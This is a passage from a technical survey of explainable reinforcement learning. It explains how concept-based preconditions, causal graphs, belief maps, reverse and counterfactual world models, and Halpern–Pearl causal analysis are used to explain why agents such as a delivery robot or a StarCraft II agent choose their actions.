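Suppose "no locked gate ahead" holds in 80% of sampled states, the classifier is right 98% of the time, and q starts at 0.5. One success with a positive reading raises q to 0.55, and ten raise it to 0.90. If the classifier then wrongly reports a locked gate in a state where driving forward works, q falls to about 0.46. If the concept held in only 20% of states, one success with a positive reading would raise q from 0.5 to 0.82, because a rare concept is unlikely to be present by coincidence. The system drops a candidate once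 its probability falls below a threshold, set to 0.01 in the experiments.

For costs, the corresponding baseline is how often the action costs at least that much in general. If high costs are rare but the action has a high cost in every sampled state with the concept, confidence rises quickly.

The researchers assumed that the concepts were independent to simplify the calculation, but many of the concepts their participants listed overlapped or meant the same thing. Neighbouring states on a random walk also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated states. The probabilities are therefore more useful for ranking candidates than for estimating how often the answers are wrong.

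### Tests on two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on Montezuma's Revenge and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. They wrote ten concepts for each of two Montezuma screens and chose four foils that fail. They also made three versions of Sokoban. In the first, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. In the second, a push cost 10 instead of 1 while the switch was off. In the third, a push cost 10 from certain pink cells.

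For Sokoban, students who didn't know the research supplied the concepts. Six students described 25 different concepts for the switch versions, and seven described 38 for the pink cells. The researchers kept 18 of the first set and 32 of the second, mainly those that came up often enough in play to train a classifier. The classifiers' average accuracy was above 99% in every game.

The search found the expected precondition or cost in all seven cases, but its confidence varied. Confidence was above 0.99 for the two cost versions of Sokoban and 0.86 for one Montezuma foil, but only about 0.5 for the other three Montezuma foils, where the missing preconditions were concepts that hold in most states. The search still found those preconditions because it had eliminated every other candidate. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend withholding answers below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.8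 would have withheld three of the four correct answers in Montezuma.

They then ran user studies with students. In the first, participants saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. For failed foils, 19 out of 20 preferred the missing precondition to a plain statement of which action failed. Participants rated its completeness at 3.5 out of 5 on average. For costly foils, the alternative was a list of what each action cost. The paper's main table gives 16 out of 20 as preferring the explanation with concepts, but its appendix gives 14. With 14, the result just misses the usual standard for significance (p ≈ 0.06 in a one-sided binomial test).

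In the second study, participants played the Sokoban version with the compulsory switch. If they tried to push the box with the switch off, the game restarted and they saw an explanation. One group read the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, an image highlighting the areas that most affect a trained agent's decisions. The researchers discarded 12 of 60 responses because the participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation.

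| Explanation | Participants | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The saliency maps highlighted the switch but couldn't show that it had to be on, so the other group had more information. The study shows that a precondition helps people learn the rules of a task, but it doesn't test whether they understand an agent better, since the participants were playing the game themselves.

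### When the vocabulary lacks the concept

If nobody has supplied a concept for the gate, the system can't include it in an explanation. In the best case, the system rejects every candidate and prompts for more concepts. But if the list includes "no yellow floor ahead" and omits the gate, and the robot never meets an open gate in the samples, the system may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

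Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using a saliency map to show the user which part of the scene matters, asking for concepts about that part, and testing those concepts in the same way as the others. They also propose shared databases of concepts for common tasks, so that each user doesn't have to start from scratch. Sreedharan and Kambhampati still list asking such targeted questions as an open problem.

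*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include several of the same researchers, describes a way to teach an agent a new concept with less work. In its example, a user wants an agent to keep out of a storage area, a concept the agent lacks. The agent does recognise when it has a broken ladder, and the user explains that it can only pick one up inside the storage area. States just before it picks up the ladder are therefore probably inside. The system asks the user to label these states and their neighbours, which takes fewer questions than asking about random states. The aim is to follow the user's preferences, but the resulting classifier for the storage area also joins the shared vocabulary.

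More recent systems have large pre-trained models propose the concepts. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates. A robot tries its skills, such as stacking one object on another, and learns the preconditions and effects of each. If two attempts at the same skill should both succeed according to its current predicates, but one fails, the system shows both to GPT-5 and asks for a predicate that tells them apart. It keeps the new predicate only if doing so helps explain the recorded attempts as a whole.

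In a simulated kitchen, a planner using the resulting model solved 74% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones. With a model written by an expert, it solved 81% and 58%. With a model built by asking GPT-5 for predicates in batches, without picking out contrasting attempts, it solved 23% and 2%. Yang and colleagues wanted to improve planning, so they measured how many problems the planner solved, not whether people understood the robot.

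*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that checks proposed predicates differently. It trains a neural classifier for each one and accepts the predicate if the training error is low enough. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, having too many concepts, by selecting the ones that matter most to the agent's decisions.

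Robots can also learn preconditions that nobody can put into words. *ConditionNET* (2025) presents a network that judges whether a camera view satisfies an action's precondition, shows its effect, or does neither. The network can alert a real robot when something goes wrong, but the researchers leave explaining why it went wrong to future work.

### Reasons for the plan and reasons of the controller

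If the delivery robot had learned its route by imitating human drivers, the system would still answer that the short route costs 7 and the detour costs 4. Those costs describe the task correctly and are a good reason to take the detour, but the robot would be taking it because the drivers did.

Sreedharan and colleagues accept this limit. Their explanations are sound if the agent reasons correctly with the model that the system samples. If it might not, they write, other tests have to check whether the agent's behaviour fits the explanation, or users may place "undeserved trust" in the agent. Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish preference accounts, which show why one decision is better than another, from process accounts, which show how the agent came to make it. They think their approach particularly suits preference accounts, and add that it is often hard to guarantee that agents trained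 by reinforcement learning use their own models correctly.

If the owners lowered the penalty enough for the short way to score better, the system could no longer give a reason against it. The imitation-trained robot would keep going round, and the system could not explain why.

A process account has to come from whatever makes the choice. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) does this for robots that run on behaviour trees, which are branching sets of checks and actions. In one example, a robot gives memory exercises, and a caregiver asks why it ended one instead of repeating the sequence. The robot answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below. The threshold is part of the tree that controls the robot.

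*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead rewrites a trained network's policy as a short logic program. The program models the controller rather than the task, but it is still a copy, and it can't express conditions that its hand-picked predicates don't cover.

In Yang and colleagues' robots, the planner uses the learned preconditions to choose skills, so "I didn't stack the cup because something was already on the plate" could be the actual reason the planner didn't choose that skill, even if GPT-5 had misread the image and the plate was empty. A separate controller produces the movements within each skill, and the learned model doesn't explain that controller.

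## Explaining an action by its predicted consequences

The delivery robot could explain why it went round the zone by predicting that the parcel would arrive in four steps without a penalty. This is one of Sakai and Nagai's "what for?" answers, which people often give. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions.

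Many trained controllers don't predict what state will follow an action, because they were trained with model-free methods such as Q-learning. To explain such a controller's actions by their consequences, someone has to add a forecast, which may have little to do with how the controller chooses.

### A causal graph from actions to rewards

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) predict an action's consequences from a causal graph that a person draws. Each node is a variable, such as the number of soldiers an agent has. Each arrow is labeled with the action through which one variable affects another, and every path ends at a node that stands for a reward.

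They call this an action influence model. It extends the structural causal model, in which every variable has an equation that calculates its value from other variables. In an action influence model, a variable has a separate equation for each action that can change it.

Their main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train an army and destroy the opponent's base. They use a simplified version with four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which affects how many units the agent has once it trains marines. Building barracks also affects the number of units, through a separate path. The number of units then affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys when it attacks.

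The person supplies only the arrows. While the agent trains, the program records the state before and after each action and fits the equations to these records by regression. For example, a step in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equation for that action. The regression estimates how strong each effect is, but it can't add arrows that the person left out.

A complete explanation of an action lists every variable on the path from the action to the rewards, with its value. A long list would overwhelm people, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which includes only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. In the depot example, the two explanations are the same because only the number of units lies between the depots and the rewards.

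To answer a "why not?" question, the program constructs an imagined state in which, according to the model, the other action would be the right choice. It takes the minimally complete explanation for each action and reports only the variables whose values differ. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks:

| | Depots | Barracks | Own units | Destroyed units | Destroyed buildings |
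|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Imagined state for building barracks | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs, so the agent answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

This answer rests on a weak comparison. Both rows have the same numbers of destroyed units and buildings, so they don't show that a depot leads to more destruction than barracks would. The agent has fewer depots than is optimal under the model, and the answer adds a goal that both actions serve.

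A graph of this kind could still distinguish the delivery robot's penalty from its slow floor. The designer would draw one arrow from entering the zone to the penalty and another to the number of steps, and the regression would show a strong effect on whichever one applied. If the designer forgot the floor, the graph could not show its effect.

### How well the graph predicts the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. For each action, the program compares the predicted value of the affected variable with its current value, then predicts the action with the largest difference. This assumes that a good agent does whatever changes its situation most. The best equations predicted the action correctly 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle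 accurately.

They also ran a study with 120 people in four groups. One group only watched clips of the agent playing. Another also read an older kind of explanation, which names a variable that the action is likely to increase. The other two groups got either standard or more detailed causal explanations, with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake.

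People given the standard causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 9.0 for the older explanations and 8.5 for the clips alone. Both differences were significant. The clips-only score was barely above the 8 points that answering "I don't know" every time would have earned. People given the more detailed causal explanations averaged 10.2, which wasn't significantly better than the clips alone. Neither version significantly raised people's trust in the agent.

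In the study, the explanations helped people predict the agent's actions. Part of the benefit may have come from learning how the game works, since anyone who knows that marines need barracks can better guess what a competent player will do next.

### Adding the agent's policy

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by Madumal and colleagues, identifies a more basic problem with the equations, which is that they model "the environment rather than the policy of the agent". They can show why an action is a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. An agent that built depots at random could get the same explanation as one that had learned when to build them.

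The follow-up therefore trains a decision tree to copy the agent's choices, with only as many leaves as the agent has actions. To explain an action, the program selects the conditions on the tree's path to that action that also lie on the action's causal chain in the graph. For a "why not?" question, it changes the state's values to just past the tree's thresholds until the tree picks the other action. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. Lowering the number of barracks to 1.99 makes the tree choose to build barracks instead, so the answer contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99.

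This comes closer to the agent's choice than the equations do. On all six tasks, the tree predicted the agent's actions better than the best of three kinds of regression:

| Task | Best equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

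But the tree is a stand-in for the agent and has the weaknesses described earlier. The program changes the number of barracks in the tree's input, not the agent's. Giving the agent a state with one barracks would test the explanation directly.

The follow-up also adds a "distal" action, a later action that the current one makes possible. The idea came from a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of what StarCraft agents were doing. They often mentioned future actions, for example that the agent was building barracks so that it could train soldiers. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns to predict the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. If a user asks why the agent is training marines instead of building barracks, the explanation can now be that it has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that more marines will enable an attack.

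The network learns which action usually comes next in a chain, but not whether the later action would have been impossible without the earlier one. The claim that one action "enables" another therefore depends on the graph and on the designer's knowledge of the game.

In one study, 90 people each saw three scenarios, one without explanations, one with the original causal explanations and one with distal explanations. In a scenario where people had to help the agent build a series of structures, they chose the right action 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with causal ones and 46% with none. In a rescue task the figures were 80%, 71% and 62%, but the advantage over causal explanations wasn't significant there or in a battle scenario. Knowing what the agent plans to do next is probably most useful to people who have to prepare for it.

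Both versions need a person to draw the graph. For the follow-up, the researchers drew graphs for the StarCraft II scenarios and the five other tasks, and they acknowledge that doing this by hand may be infeasible in larger domains.

### Recording expected states during training

Yau and colleagues record the future states that contribute to each Q-value as the agent learns it, because those states can't be recovered from the Q-value alone. This method doesn't require a causal graph.

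Suppose the delivery robot has a Q-value of 6 for its next move. This could mean a certain delivery in four steps, worth 10 − 4 = 6. It could also mean an 80% chance of delivery in two steps and a 20% chance of failing after two steps:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6

The owners would want to know which one it is, but both give the same number.

Yau and colleagues prove the point with an example that involves no chance. An agent can go up or down from its starting position, and then up or down again. Going up twice or down twice earns 2, while the mixed routes earn 1. Both first moves have a Q-value of 2, and the starting position has a value of 2 whether the agent will go up twice or down twice. They conclude that no method can reliably recover the expected future from a trained agent's Q-values alone.

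Running the finished policy in a simulator shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. To show the difference, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent's record overestimated the chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped early. Simulated games with properly dealt cards would show the agent stopping early but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

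They call the record a belief map, although it is only a table of expected visits. For every state s and action a, the map H(s,a) lists how often the agent should later be in each state and take each action there, with later visits counting for less. The program updates it whenever it updates the Q-value:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α (1ₛ,ₐ + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a))

Here 1ₛ,ₐ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This is the Q-learning rule with 1ₛ,ₐ, which records a visit, in place of the reward.

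Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. The sum and the Q-value both start at zero, and every update changes them in the same way, so they stay equal. This proof assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. For blackjack, where the dealer's hand also matters, Yau and colleagues met this condition by adding separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust.

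With similar extra states for the delivery robot, the maps separate the two meanings of 6:

| | Expected steps | Expected deliveries | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain delivery | 4 | 1 | 4 × (−1) + 1 × 10 = 6 |
| Risky delivery | 2 | 0.8 | 2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 10 = 6 |

The maps also distinguish the penalty from the slow floor. With the penalty, the map for the short way contains two steps, one with a reward of −6, while with the slow floor it contains six steps at −1 each. An owner who has the map and the list of rewards can see which one makes the short way unattractive.

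In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the best and second-best actions. In one state, the maps showed two equally good routes. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

The agent picks its actions from the Q-values and does not use the map, so editing the map after training would not change its actions. The map still explains the agent better than a hand-drawn graph can, because it breaks down the Q-value that determines the action. If the agent has learned a wrong Q-value, the map contains the same error.

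This guarantee holds only for Q-values stored in a table. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that starts from random weights, so the map and the Q-values differ from the start. Yau and colleagues train a second network to estimate the map, and warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The size of the maps is another limit. The taxi game has only 500 states and 6 actions, but storing a full map for each of its 3,000 state-action pairs takes 9 million numbers. A robot with a camera would need some way to group its states, and Yau and colleagues suggest using concepts that people understand.

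### Showing the world the agent expected

Some agents learn to predict the consequences of their actions. The reinforcement learning system DreamerV3, for example, learns a world model from experience and trains its policy largely on the model's predictions. The world model can also predict what would have happened if the agent had taken the action the user preferred. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that this prediction doesn't explain why the agent chose a different one.

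A reverse world model predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them. It trains alongside the ordinary world model on the same recordings, played backwards and without the rewards. Each image is paired with the action that led to it.

To answer a question, the system runs the ordinary model forwards with the preferred action, then runs the reverse model from the predicted result. It shows the user the resulting image as the world in which the agent would have taken that action. If the delivery robot had always trained with a grey floor, the image might show a grey floor where the real one is yellow. The owners could then try covering the yellow floor instead of retraining the robot.

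If both models were perfect and each state had only one possible predecessor, going forwards and then backwards with the same action would return the robot's actual state. The image differs from reality because the reverse model generates states like those in its training data. It therefore shows a familiar situation in which the action led to a similar result. Feeding the generated state to the policy would be a simple way to check whether the agent would choose the same action there.

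Singh and colleagues tested the images on 70 people. They trained four agents to make coffee in a small two-dimensional world, using strange recipes that could call for lava so that common sense wouldn't help participants. To make the agents brittle, the researchers trained each one in a kitchen that never changed. They then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or wasted time. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated image for each snapshot. Participants had to pick the right object and the right change from lists of four each, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

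| Change to the kitchen | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| All | 65% | 27% |

All of these differences were significant. People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. They took about as long as the others.

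The last kind of change is the most interesting for explaining a controller. The agent's behaviour depended on the missing object even though the recipe didn't need it, just as the delivery robot's behaviour might depend on the colour of the floor. A description of the task alone would not reveal such a dependence, and even with the images, only about a quarter of participants found it.

The comparison doesn't show how much the reverse model contributed. People in the other group never saw how the kitchen looked in training, and a photograph of it might have helped them just as much. A photograph would be less useful for an agent that trained in thousands of different kitchens, where the model would have to identify which features matter. Singh and colleagues hope that users could change an agent's behaviour by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

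The reverse model also plays no part in choosing actions. But the ordinary world model helped train the policy, so its predictions are among the structuring causes of what the agent does. A prediction causes an action more directly when a planner compares predictions while choosing an action, as the next section describes.

### What would have happened under the same conditions

A user may also ask about an outcome. For example, if the robot took the detour and arrived late because the corridor was crowded, the user may ask whether it would have been on time if it had gone straight.

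The robot couldn't detect the crowd when it chose its route, so the crowd didn't affect its choice. The average time each route takes is enough to explain that choice. To find out whether the choice was bad or just unlucky, the owners need to know how long the other route would have taken that day.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model can't learn from ordinary records alone what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose each of two routes is slow on half of all days, and the robot has a slow trip on the route it chose instead of going straight. Going straight would also have been slow if the same crowds slow both routes, but quick if people crowd into one corridor when they leave the other. Each day's record contains only one route, so the data are the same in both cases.

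The proof represents the hidden disturbance as a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It compares two possible worlds. In both, the outcome of action a is U. The outcome of action a′ is also U in the first world, but 1 − U in the second. Each action's outcomes are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both worlds. But if action a gave 0.9, a′ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

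More data or a larger network wouldn't help. A generative model that infers the hidden disturbance from the outcome and reuses it for the other action wouldn't help either, because its disturbances are only internal labels, and rearranging the labels for one action can leave all the model's predictions about the recorded data unchanged.

The same limit applies to the regression equations in action influence models. They estimate what usually follows an action, which puts them on the second rung of Pearl's ladder, even though they are used to answer "why not?" questions.

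The paper's proposed repair is to reuse the error in the original prediction:

estimate for a′ = observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a

For example, a boat might be in an unseen current. The world model predicts that the boat will travel 10 metres on one heading and 6 metres on another. The boat takes the first heading and travels 12 metres. The formula attributes the extra 2 metres to the current and adds them to the prediction for the other heading, giving an estimate of 8 metres.

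This requires no retraining, but it assumes that the disturbance would have had the same effect under both actions. It would work for crowds that slow both routes equally, but not for people who move between the corridors. The data can't show whether this assumption holds, so the justification has to come from physics. When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, each needs time to change the effect of the other. As a result, at least for short time steps, the share of the disturbance's effect that the formula misses, measured as variance, shrinks with the square of the time step. The paper also proves that no method with the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case.

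The researchers tested the formula in simulators, where they could replay an event with the same disturbance and a different action. In four of them, including a robot hand and a robot arm, the ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variation in what actually happened under the alternative actions. With the correction, the same models explained 86–96%. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the observed outcome explained only about 50%. For an underwater vehicle, the corrected models reached 90–94% after training on sixteen times as much data.

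These figures depend on converting image features into physical quantities, such as joint angles, which requires labelled images. Without labels, the correction still explained 73–94% in the first four simulators.

Another test took an event that had just occurred and required a planner to find the action that would have reached a goal. The planner succeeded in 35–69% of cases when its world models had the correction and in 9–25% when the same models lacked it. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

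The correction fails when the disturbance changes how well the action works. For example, when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command, larger commands lose more. In a test of this fault on the robot hand, the correction to the image features explained only 6–11% of the variation, while the uncorrected models explained 41–42%. The correction also fails when a small disturbance determines whether a robot touches an object. For the speed of a pushed block, it did worse than ignoring the outcome, even with perfect average predictions. Another problem arises if the recorded actions were responses to the disturbance. If a human driver could feel a current that was missing from the model's inputs, and steered against it, the model's predictions would mix the effect of the steering with that of the current.

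Robot arms work mostly by touching things, so the failure at contacts is serious for them. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove the same limit for robot arms and add that ordinary records can't determine how often switching to another action would do harm. They propose a world model that infers hidden properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then builds a new causal graph for each alternative action. For example, a push might create a contact between two blocks, while a grasp would not. The link between the alternatives comes from this assumed structure, which the model shares across all actions. They describe simulator experiments to test the model but report no results.

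## Rewards, transitions and values as causes in a planning robot

A planning robot computes its choice from rewards and transition probabilities, so an analyst can change one of these numbers and recompute the choice. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, which extends their earlier *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Their model represents the calculation that produces the robot's policy, whereas Madumal and colleagues' action influence models represent how a game works.

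### Which numbers change the route

In the original zone, which has a penalty and a normal floor, the delivery robot goes round because the detour is worth 6 and the two-step short way only 3. Changing one number at a time gives these thresholds:

| Number changed | Actual value | The robot takes the short way if it is | Because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone penalty, p | 5 | below 2 | 8 − p > 6 |
| Length of the detour, n | 4 steps | above 7 steps | 3 > 10 − n |
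| Cost of a step, c | 1 | above 2.5 | 5 − 2c > 10 − 4c |
| Delivery reward, D | 10 | (never) | D − 7 < D − 4 |

The penalty, the length of the detour and the step cost all cause the robot to go round rather than through. The delivery reward doesn't, because it adds the same amount to both routes. It is a cause of the robot leaving the depot at all, because if staying there earns nothing, the robot stays once the reward falls below 4.

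The length of the detour is part of the transition function. Suppose each move along the detour succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The detour then takes 4/q steps on average, and the robot switches to the short way once q falls below 4/7, or about 0.57.

### When no single change is enough

Changing one number at a time fails when the zone has both a penalty and a slow floor, because either one is enough to keep the robot out. Nashed and colleagues handle such cases with a definition of cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

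The definition applies to a structural causal model, which has three parts. The background variables U keep their values throughout the analysis. The variables V may be causes or effects. The equations M calculate each variable in V from the others. To intervene on a variable, the analyst sets its value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

The event to explain, φ, is that the robot takes the detour and not the short way, so it contains both the action and the foil. Let X be a variable, or a set of variables, with the actual value x. Then X = x is a weak cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

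1. X has the value x, and φ happens.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with values w, such that:
   - (A) setting X = x′ and W = w makes φ false;
   - (B) with X at x, φ stays true whether all, some or none of the variables in W take their new values. This must also hold when the analyst fixes any of the remaining variables at their original values.

W is called the witness set. If it is empty, the definition reduces to the test of changing X alone. An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause.

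In the zone with two obstacles, the floor can be the witness for the penalty. On a normal floor, the short way is worth 3 with the penalty and 8 without it, so removing the penalty changes the route. With the penalty, the robot goes round on either floor, as condition B requires. The penalty is therefore a cause. The floor is also a cause by the same reasoning, with the penalty as its witness. Together they form a weak cause but not an actual cause, since each is a weak cause by itself.

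Condition B keeps irrelevant variables from counting as causes. Without it, the delivery reward would count as a cause in the original zone, because raising the reward to 20 and removing the penalty makes the robot cross. But removing the penalty is enough, since the robot then crosses even with the reward at 10.

The responsibility of a cause is:

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

Here |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. In the original zone the penalty has a responsibility of 1, and in the zone with two obstacles the penalty and the floor have 1/2 each. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced this measure, which is based on the smallest number of changes that would make a candidate cause decisive. For example, if someone wins an election 11–0, five voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5,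 each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. The measure deliberately leaves out intentions, so it is not a moral judgement.

### Two causal models of one planner

Nashed and colleagues build one model for causes in the robot's current situation and another for causes in its task.

The first model concerns state factors, which are the variables that make up a state, such as the robot's position or whether there is a sign ahead. The rewards, transitions, starting probabilities and discount factor are all in the background. The equations have three layers:

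- each factor fᵢ has its current value;
- the robot is in state s exactly when every factor has the value that defines s;
- the robot takes action a exactly when it is in s and its policy assigns a to s.

The policy stays fixed, so this model shows what the same robot would do in a different situation. It can support the answer "I went round because there was a sign ahead". It works for any policy, including a bad one, but it can't show why the robot has that policy.

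The second model puts only the discount factor γ in the background. Its equations are the ones a planner solves:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s,a,s′) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

π(s) = the action a with the highest Σ T(s,a,s′) · [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy. Changing a reward or a transition probability changes the values of earlier states and may change the action. This model can therefore distinguish the penalty from the slow floor.

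The paper's equation for choosing an action leaves out the immediate reward and the discount factor, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, it would have the robot compare only the values of the positions after the first step. These are 9 in the zone and 7 on the detour, so the robot would drive into the zone.

The value of a future state is harder to treat as a cause. A robot one step from a delivery has a value of 9 because the delivery earns 10 and the step costs 1. Setting that value to 5 while leaving the rewards alone contradicts the equation that defines it. For values, Nashed and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb instead of the formal definition. They calculate the influence of each possible next state as:

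I(s,s′) = |V(s′) · T(s,π(s),s′)| / |V(s)|

A search keeps the few most influential states at each step, up to a chosen distance ahead, and the explanation cites the features they share. In one example, the robot's move has a 0.6 probability of leading to goal 2, but the search picks out goal 1 because it contributes more to the expected value. Nobody has tested whether changing goal 1 would change the move.

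### How the choice of variables changes the answer

In the paper's case study, a robot moves on a grid with four goals, some hazards and places where it can get repaired. At one junction it goes left. The researchers limit rewards to between −100 and 100 and search the four goal rewards for causes of this move. They find two, the 80 points for goal 1 and the −40 for goal 3. The reward for goal 4 is already at 100, and no value within the limits for goal 2 changes the move by itself.

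Another scenario changes only the repair reward, so that a repair earns 2 points instead of losing 1. The robot still goes left, but the reward for goal 1 is no longer a cause, because repeated repairs are now worth more to the robot than going to goal 1. The repair reward was not itself found to be a cause, even though changing it removed the goal 1 reward from the list. Nashed and colleagues point out that an engineer could use such a result to notice a badly specified reward.

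The same thing happens with the delivery robot. If the penalty in the zone with two obstacles can only be 0 or 5, it is a cause only with the floor as a witness, and its responsibility is 1/2. If the owners could also give the robot a bonus for entering, any bonus above 2 would change the route even on the slow floor. The penalty would then be a cause without any witness, with a responsibility of 1. No repair to the floor could change the route by itself, because even an instant crossing would be worth only 10 − 5 = 5.

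Putting variables in the background can hide a cause completely. The case study looks at one type of cause at a time, such as rewards, with transitions in the background. In the zone with two obstacles, suppose only the penalty (0 or 5) and the floor (normal or slow) can vary. A search for reward causes finds nothing, because removing the penalty isn't enough on a slow floor, and a search for transition causes finds nothing either. Only a search that treats both as possible causes finds them.

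Which variables count as causes also depends on how the analyst groups the numbers. The table of thresholds treats the delivery reward as one number, but a reward function can assign separate rewards to the last step of each route. If these are two variables, lowering the reward at the end of the detour below 7 makes the robot take the short way, so that reward becomes a cause. To save computation, Nashed and colleagues recommend varying a general rule where there is one, such as a single probability of slipping for the whole grid, but this can also change which variables count as causes.

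Halpern and Pearl accept this dependence. *Causes and Explanations* calls the choice of background variables and permitted changes "subjective" and says it depends partly on the model's purpose. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. The second voter has a responsibility of 1/2 if the first may split the 8 votes evenly, since the other 3 would then decide the result, but has no responsibility if the first must cast all 8 together, since the 3 votes can then never affect the result.

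The answers aren't arbitrary, because once the analyst has fixed the model, whether the penalty is a cause can be calculated. For the robot's owners, a sensible range contains the changes they could make, such as penalties they would be willing to set and floors they could afford to lay. An explanation that omits the range is incomplete, because "the penalty caused the detour" may be true for one range and false for another.

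### How MeanRESP scores a cause

MeanRESP, the algorithm that Nashed and colleagues use for most of their experiments, finds weak causes and gives each one a score. For a candidate X, it starts with no witnesses (β = 0) and works as follows:

1. Choose a witness set W of size β and a set of values w for it.
2. Keep X at its actual value and apply every subset of the changes in w. If any of them changes the robot's action, reject this w, because condition B fails.
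3. Otherwise, apply all of w and try every other value of X. Count the values that change the action, and divide by the number of allowed values.
4. Repeat for every W and w of this size, average the results, counting rejected cases as zero, and divide by 1 + β.

If the score is above zero, X is a weak cause and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds one more witness and tries again. A generalised version adds up the scores for witness sets of every size.

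For a cause that needs no witness, the score is the share of allowed values that change the action. If the delivery robot's penalty can be any whole number from 0 to 10, only 0 and 1 change the route, so the score is 2/11, or about 0.18. If the penalty can only go up to 5, the score rises to 2/6, or about 0.33, for the same robot and task.

One of the grid scenarios shows this too. Going left leads to a goal worth 80 wherever the robot ends up, while going right leads to one worth either 70 or 100. If we ignore steps and discounting, going right is better when the chance of reaching the goal worth 100 is above one third. About two thirds of the range from 0 to 1 is above that, and MeanRESP's score for this transition is 0.66.

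A cause that needs a witness gets a much lower score. In the zone with two obstacles, the penalty and the floor each have two possible values. Half of the floor settings make the penalty matter, and with the floor set to normal, one of the two penalty values changes the route. The score is therefore (1/2 × 1/2) / 2 = 1/8, although the formal responsibility is 1/2. A low score may mean that a cause needs help from other variables or that few of its allowed values would change the action, and the score alone doesn't show which.

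The algorithm builds on a score for explaining the decisions of classifiers. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the score with Alice, whose bank refuses her a loan. One earlier customer, identical except for being born in Luxembourg, got the loan. Being born outside Luxembourg therefore passes the test for a cause, but it is a poor explanation, since nearly everyone else like Alice was also refused. Bertossi and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to common values. The exact version of MeanRESP instead counts all allowed values equally, so a penalty that no owner would set counts as much as a likely one.

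### Exact answers and their cost

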